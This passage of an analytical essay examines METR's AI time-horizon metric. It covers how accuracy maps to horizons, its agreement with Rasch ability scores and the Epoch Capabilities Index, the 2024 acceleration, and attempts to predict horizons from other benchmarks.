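An idealised suite gives the same figure. Suppose the human times of its tasks are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from one second to 30 hours, and a model passes every task shorter than its horizon and fails every longer one. Thirty hours is 108,000 seconds, or about 16.7 doublings of one second. The model's score s is then the number of doublings from one second to its horizon h, divided by 16.7:

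s = log₂(h)/16.7, so h = 2^(16.7s) seconds

Each doubling of the horizon adds 1/16.7 to the score, or about six percentage points. The table applies this to the scores the commenter quoted, next to METR's horizons (TH1.0).

| Model | Share of tasks passed | Horizon on the idealised suite | METR's horizon (TH1.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 66% | 35 min | 94 min |
| GPT-5 | 70% | 56 min | 138 min |
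| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75% | 99 min | 289 min |

The ratios between horizons agree well: the nine-point accuracy gap between o3 and Opus 4.5 corresponds to a factor of 2.8 on the idealised suite and 3.1 in METR's figures. The idealised suite's absolute horizons are two and a half to three times shorter than METR's because METR's tasks aren't spread evenly. Lewis estimates that the very short SWAA tasks make up the easiest quarter of METR's suite, and that few tasks fall between 30 seconds and four minutes. More of the score therefore depends on long tasks, so the same score corresponds to a longer horizon.

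A model's real success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer. This changes little in the middle of the suite, because passes on tasks longer than the horizon offset failures on shorter ones. Near the upper end, the suite has too few longer tasks to offset those failures. With a slope β of 0.6, doubling the horizon from 12 to 24 hours adds only about 3.5 points on the idealised suite. A one-point error in the score then changes the estimated horizon by about 22%, compared with 12% in the middle.

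Goel recovered the exponential trend from even less information. He used only each model's overall accuracy on HCAST and the lengths of the tasks, not which tasks each model had passed, and set the slope β to 0.7 for every model. This works because, when all models share a slope and attempt every task, the logistic fit gives the same horizon to any two models with the same weighted score. METR lets each model have its own slope, so which tasks a model passes still matters somewhat. That is how a perfect record on short tasks could shorten the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 in Barry's test.

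### Why the trend is not a tautology

The conversion turns steady gains in accuracy into exponential growth in horizons, but it doesn't make the gains steady. If models stopped improving for a year, their horizons would stop growing too. Another commenter raised this objection to Goel's claim that solving one more task almost guarantees that a new model continues the trend. Whether the model continues the trend depends on when it solves that task.

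A METR researcher, speaking personally, named three facts behind the trend: the times humans take to complete the tasks are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, models' raw scores on the tasks rise at a roughly constant rate, and models consistently find longer tasks harder. METR chose the first, but the other two are findings about models, and either could have turned out differently. For example, a model that passed 75% of tasks at every length would have a flat success curve and no 50% horizon.

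The first fact also matters less than it seems, because the spread of task lengths in a suite affects accuracy more than it affects the horizon. Suppose the human times were spread evenly from zero to 30 hours. Models with horizons of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 hours would score about 3%, 7%, 13%, 27% and 53%. Accuracy would seem to accelerate, while the horizons would double just as before. The steady rise in accuracy is therefore the more artificial of the two trends, since it depends on which lengths the task writers chose.

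Barry found that dropping the SWAA tasks from METR's suite changed horizons by less than 10% (TH1.1). Accuracy can change much more. A model that scores 75% and passes all the SWAA tasks would score only 67% without them, which at six points per doubling is roughly equivalent to losing more than one doubling. Horizons are more stable because they account for how long the tasks take humans. That doesn't make them fully stable, since many shifted when METR moved from TH1.0 to TH1.1.

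### Ability scores without the minutes

Nguyen and Fithian came close to removing human time from the chart altogether. They call the ability scores, α, from their task-difficulty fit Rasch abilities, after the simplest kind of item response model. Instead of converting these scores into horizons through human time, they plotted

2^(u + vα) minutes

where u and v are two constants, the same for all models, chosen to bring the result as close as possible to METR's horizons.

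The rescaled abilities matched METR's horizons almost exactly, with an R² of 0.996. If the horizons are spread evenly over about eight doublings, the typical error is about 10%, far smaller than the uncertainty in any one horizon. They were also closer to METR's horizons than Nguyen and Fithian's own time horizon estimates, which differ from METR's mainly in the flat region between 2 and 30 minutes.

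They say the match occurs because a model's estimated ability depends on its results on every task, so an irregularity confined to a few task lengths hardly changes it. They add that METR's measurement could still be valuable as a measurement of ability rather than time.

This supports Lewis, but the match is less independent than it looks, because the task-difficulty fit uses human times as a prior estimate of each task's difficulty, and METR's own horizons set u and v. The result still shows that the shape of the trend is already in the passes and failures. Any change of pace on METR's chart, including the one in 2024, must therefore come from the models' results on these tasks and not from the conversion into minutes.

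### Does every doubling mean the same?

The best defence of the conversion to minutes is that minutes, unlike ability scores, have a meaningful zero and ratios. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) describes the horizon as the amount of serial human labour that an AI can replace with a 50% success rate. A horizon of zero means that the AI replaces no labour, and two hours of labour is twice one hour, whereas an IQ of zero does not mean no intelligence.

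Lewis replies that the minutes cannot be taken literally as a measure of capability. Claude Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 293 minutes and Claude Opus 4.6 has one of 719 minutes (TH1.1, after the correction of 3 March 2026). Measured in minutes, the gain from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was larger than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. On the 80% horizon, the gain was still 40% as large as all earlier progress. Multiplying the minutes by a constant does not solve this, because the relative sizes of the gains stay the same.

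Counted in doublings, the same step is 1.3 out of roughly 14 since GPT-2, which is much more believable. The defence then has to be that equal ratios of human time matter equally. Lewis gives a reason to expect this, though he uses it to argue that the chart is less dramatic than it looks. In studies of people taking tests, completion times vary on a roughly logarithmic scale, and a less able person takes some constant multiple of a more able person's time. If human time grows exponentially with difficulty, a model whose ability rises steadily will have an exponentially growing horizon, and the exponential would come from how long people take rather than from AI.

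A member of the team that built METR's suite gave a similar explanation but drew a different conclusion. A task one level more complex usually breaks down into several tasks of the level below, as getting groceries breaks down into driving to the shop, shopping and driving back. Task time therefore grows exponentially with complexity, but that time is real work that someone has to do.

Three kinds of evidence bear on whether equal ratios in time horizon are equal gains. The relationship with difficulty for AI is close to a straight line on METR's suite, except in the flat region. The relationship with other benchmarks is also fairly regular. The evidence is weakest for practical value, which is what most readers care about.

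The same METR team member argued that an agent with twice the horizon shouldn't feel twice as useful. Its user steps in half as often, but each intervention takes longer because there is more code to understand and the failures are more complicated. The team member guessed that, on tasks much longer than the agent's horizon, a doubling might make work only about 1.2 times as fast. If that factor were constant, each doubling would still give the same proportional speedup, though a smaller one than the chart suggests. For example, growth from one hour to five is about 2.3 doublings, which would make work about 1.5 times as fast.

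Lewis reports that over roughly that range, METR's studies of software engineers went from a 20% slowdown to a 20% speed-up, which is also a factor of about 1.5. The agreement may well be luck, since one figure is a guess and the other comes from two studies, the later of which Lewis gives many caveats. He also gives an example that suggests doublings are not equally valuable. Coding agents changed the way many programmers work around the time of Opus 4.5, yet the horizon stayed on trend. A doubling that makes agents good enough to be useful may matter far more than the one before it.

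He prefers economic measures such as prices, revenue and employment. These are also hard to interpret, but it is obvious why a doubling of unemployment would matter.

### Is the Epoch Capabilities Index independent support?

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) seems to confirm METR's trend without using human time. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it, which works from whole-benchmark scores:

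score = σ(a(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is the benchmark's slope. This is METR's success curve with C in place of log h and D in place of log t. Epoch AI infers D from the models' scores, while METR sets it from the time humans take. No outside unit fixes the scale, so Epoch chose one on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

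Epoch AI says the scale is linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Lewis objects that this depends on the choice of a logistic function, which treats a rise from 27% to 50% on a benchmark as equal to one from 73% to 88%. Another S-shaped function would space the models differently. METR's fit makes the same assumption, but it can be checked against human time, which is how Nguyen and Fithian found the flat region.

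The two scales agree fairly well. When Epoch AI launched the index, it estimated that about five points correspond to one doubling of the horizon. The table compares index values from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* with METR's January 2026 horizons (TH1.1, before the correction). The last column gives the points gained per doubling since GPT-4.

| Model | ECI (interval) | 50% horizon | Points per doubling since GPT-4 |
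|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 125.8 (114.6–132.7) | 3.5 min | |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 141.6 (138.1–143.5) | 60 min | 3.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 143.1 (139.8–145.1) | 101 min | 3.6 |
| o3 | 146.8 (143.9–148.9) | 121 min | 4.1 |
| GPT-5 | 150 (fixed) | 214 min | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 149.9 (146.6–152.6) | 320 min | 3.7 |

The rate is nearly constant, which is consistent with the view that equal ratios of time are equal steps in ability. However, every figure in the last column depends on GPT-4's very uncertain index value. GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 also have the same index value, but their horizons differ by half.

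Agreement between time horizons and benchmark scores over several years is weak evidence that they measure the same thing. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* found a median rank correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks in different fields and 0.79 within a field. It warns that benchmarks covering a long period, such as METR's horizons, correlate more strongly because models released years apart differ on almost any task.

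The index is no longer fully separate from METR's data either. At launch, *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* said that METR's benchmarks were not among the nearly 40 included but might be added. Epoch AI's current list includes METR's horizons. One benchmark among dozens can't explain why the two trends agree, but newer values of the index are not an independent check on the horizon.

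### The shared speed-up of 2024

The two measures also sped up at about the same time. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, the best index score rose by about eight points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. At four to five points per doubling, 15 points a year implies a horizon that doubles every 97 to 122 days. This range lies between METR's doubling times for models since 2024 and since 2023 (TH1.1, before the correction). Epoch AI estimates that growth accelerated by 90% for the index and by 40% for the horizon, the latter in October 2024, and treats the two results as consistent.

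Lewis suggests that both could come from the same artefact. Benchmark developers target tasks that current and near-future models can almost do, so a wave of mathematics, coding and reasoning benchmarks arrived with the reasoning models. He found that benchmarks released from 2024 on have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as those of older ones. On a steep benchmark, a small gain in capability produces a large gain in score, so a fit that underestimates the steepness will overestimate the gain in capability.

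Epoch's method estimates a slope for each benchmark, which should prevent this, but it also uses a penalty that pulls the slopes together. When Lewis turned the penalty off, the new benchmarks came out about twice as steep. If the larger ratio is right, the index overstates recent gains relative to earlier ones by about a third (2/1.5), and the 90% acceleration would shrink to roughly 40%. This is a rough calculation from averages, and slopes estimated without a penalty are noisy, but it suggests that the artefact could account for only about half of the speed-up in the index.

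Lewis points to the transition from SWAA to HCAST tasks in METR's horizon measurements. An HCAST task is roughly a chain of single steps, so small gains on each step become large gains on longer tasks, as in Ord's constant-hazard account. Progress should therefore appear to accelerate once models can answer the SWAA questions.

GPT-4 had already passed 98% of SWAA in March 2023 (TH1.0), so nearly all later gains came from the other tasks, yet METR's trend steepened only in 2024. The shift from SWAA to the other tasks could therefore explain slower growth before GPT-4 better than the steepening after it. In TH1.1, METR also gave the same tasks to every model since GPT-4, whereas Epoch's index often scores newer models on newer benchmarks, so new benchmarks can't have distorted the horizon in the same way.

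Lewis calls his evidence "far from conclusive". He notes that the WeirdML benchmark, which has a shallower slope, showed no acceleration, and that a mathematics index with one older, shallower benchmark seemed to bend less than the ECI. Epoch AI attributes the WeirdML result to the benchmark's limits on attempts and tools. The data can't yet distinguish that explanation from the shallower slope.

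The index is best read as partial support. Most of its benchmarks never used human completion times, so those times cannot be the only source of the speed-up. However, the index shares METR's emphasis on programming and mathematics.

### Estimating a horizon from other benchmarks

If the horizon were only accuracy in another unit, analysts should be able to work it out from other scores. One forum writer tried this in February 2026 for Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, before METR had published either model's horizon:

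1. The writer added four benchmarks to Epoch's data, because the new models had few scores on the existing ones. They were SWE-Bench Pro, ARC-AGI-2, GDPval-AA and Terminal-Bench 2.0.
2. A refit of the item response model, on ten benchmarks of agentic work or hard reasoning, gave each model a capability score.
3. A straight line through eight models from 2025 linked the logarithm of METR's horizon to that score, with more weight on the stronger models.

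The line predicted GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 very well. For the new models, the writer's followers had guessed time horizons of 7.9 hours for Opus 4.6 and 8.7 for Codex. The fit gave a similar figure for Codex but a far higher one for Opus 4.6, mostly because of its score on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles that came out as the hardest benchmark in the fit. The writer suspected that developers had published their most flattering results, and guessed 8.7 hours for Opus 4.6.

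Then Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a long list of scores. It did extremely well on ARC-AGI-2, so the refit lowered the estimated difficulty of that benchmark and raised that of SWE-Bench Pro. Opus 4.6's ARC-AGI-2 score now counted for much less, and its predicted horizon fell slightly below Codex's, although none of its own results had changed. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest predicted horizon, at 11 hours.

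One model could do this because few models had taken the newer benchmarks, so each score strongly affected the estimated difficulty. Epoch AI notes that its own index values can also shift for models with no new data. METR avoids this by fixing difficulty in advance. METR's figure for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours (TH1.1, after the correction), so the revised estimate was too low, though well within METR's interval.

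Estimates are steadier when they come from many benchmarks that one company runs on all its models. Anthropic publishes its own version of the index, which includes internal benchmarks. Barry's *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* read the index values off a chart, and those values predicted the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon with an R² above 0.99. According to one reader's notes on *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the original method had an R² of 0.75 on held-out data.

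Barry's line predicted a 50% horizon of 40.3 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which is beyond what METR's suite can measure, and an 80% horizon of 5.5 hours, which he expected METR to be able to check. METR's chart later showed an 80% horizon of about four hours, by Naam's reading (TH1.1, after the correction). The prediction was therefore about 40% too long, or roughly half a doubling, for a model at the top of the scale.
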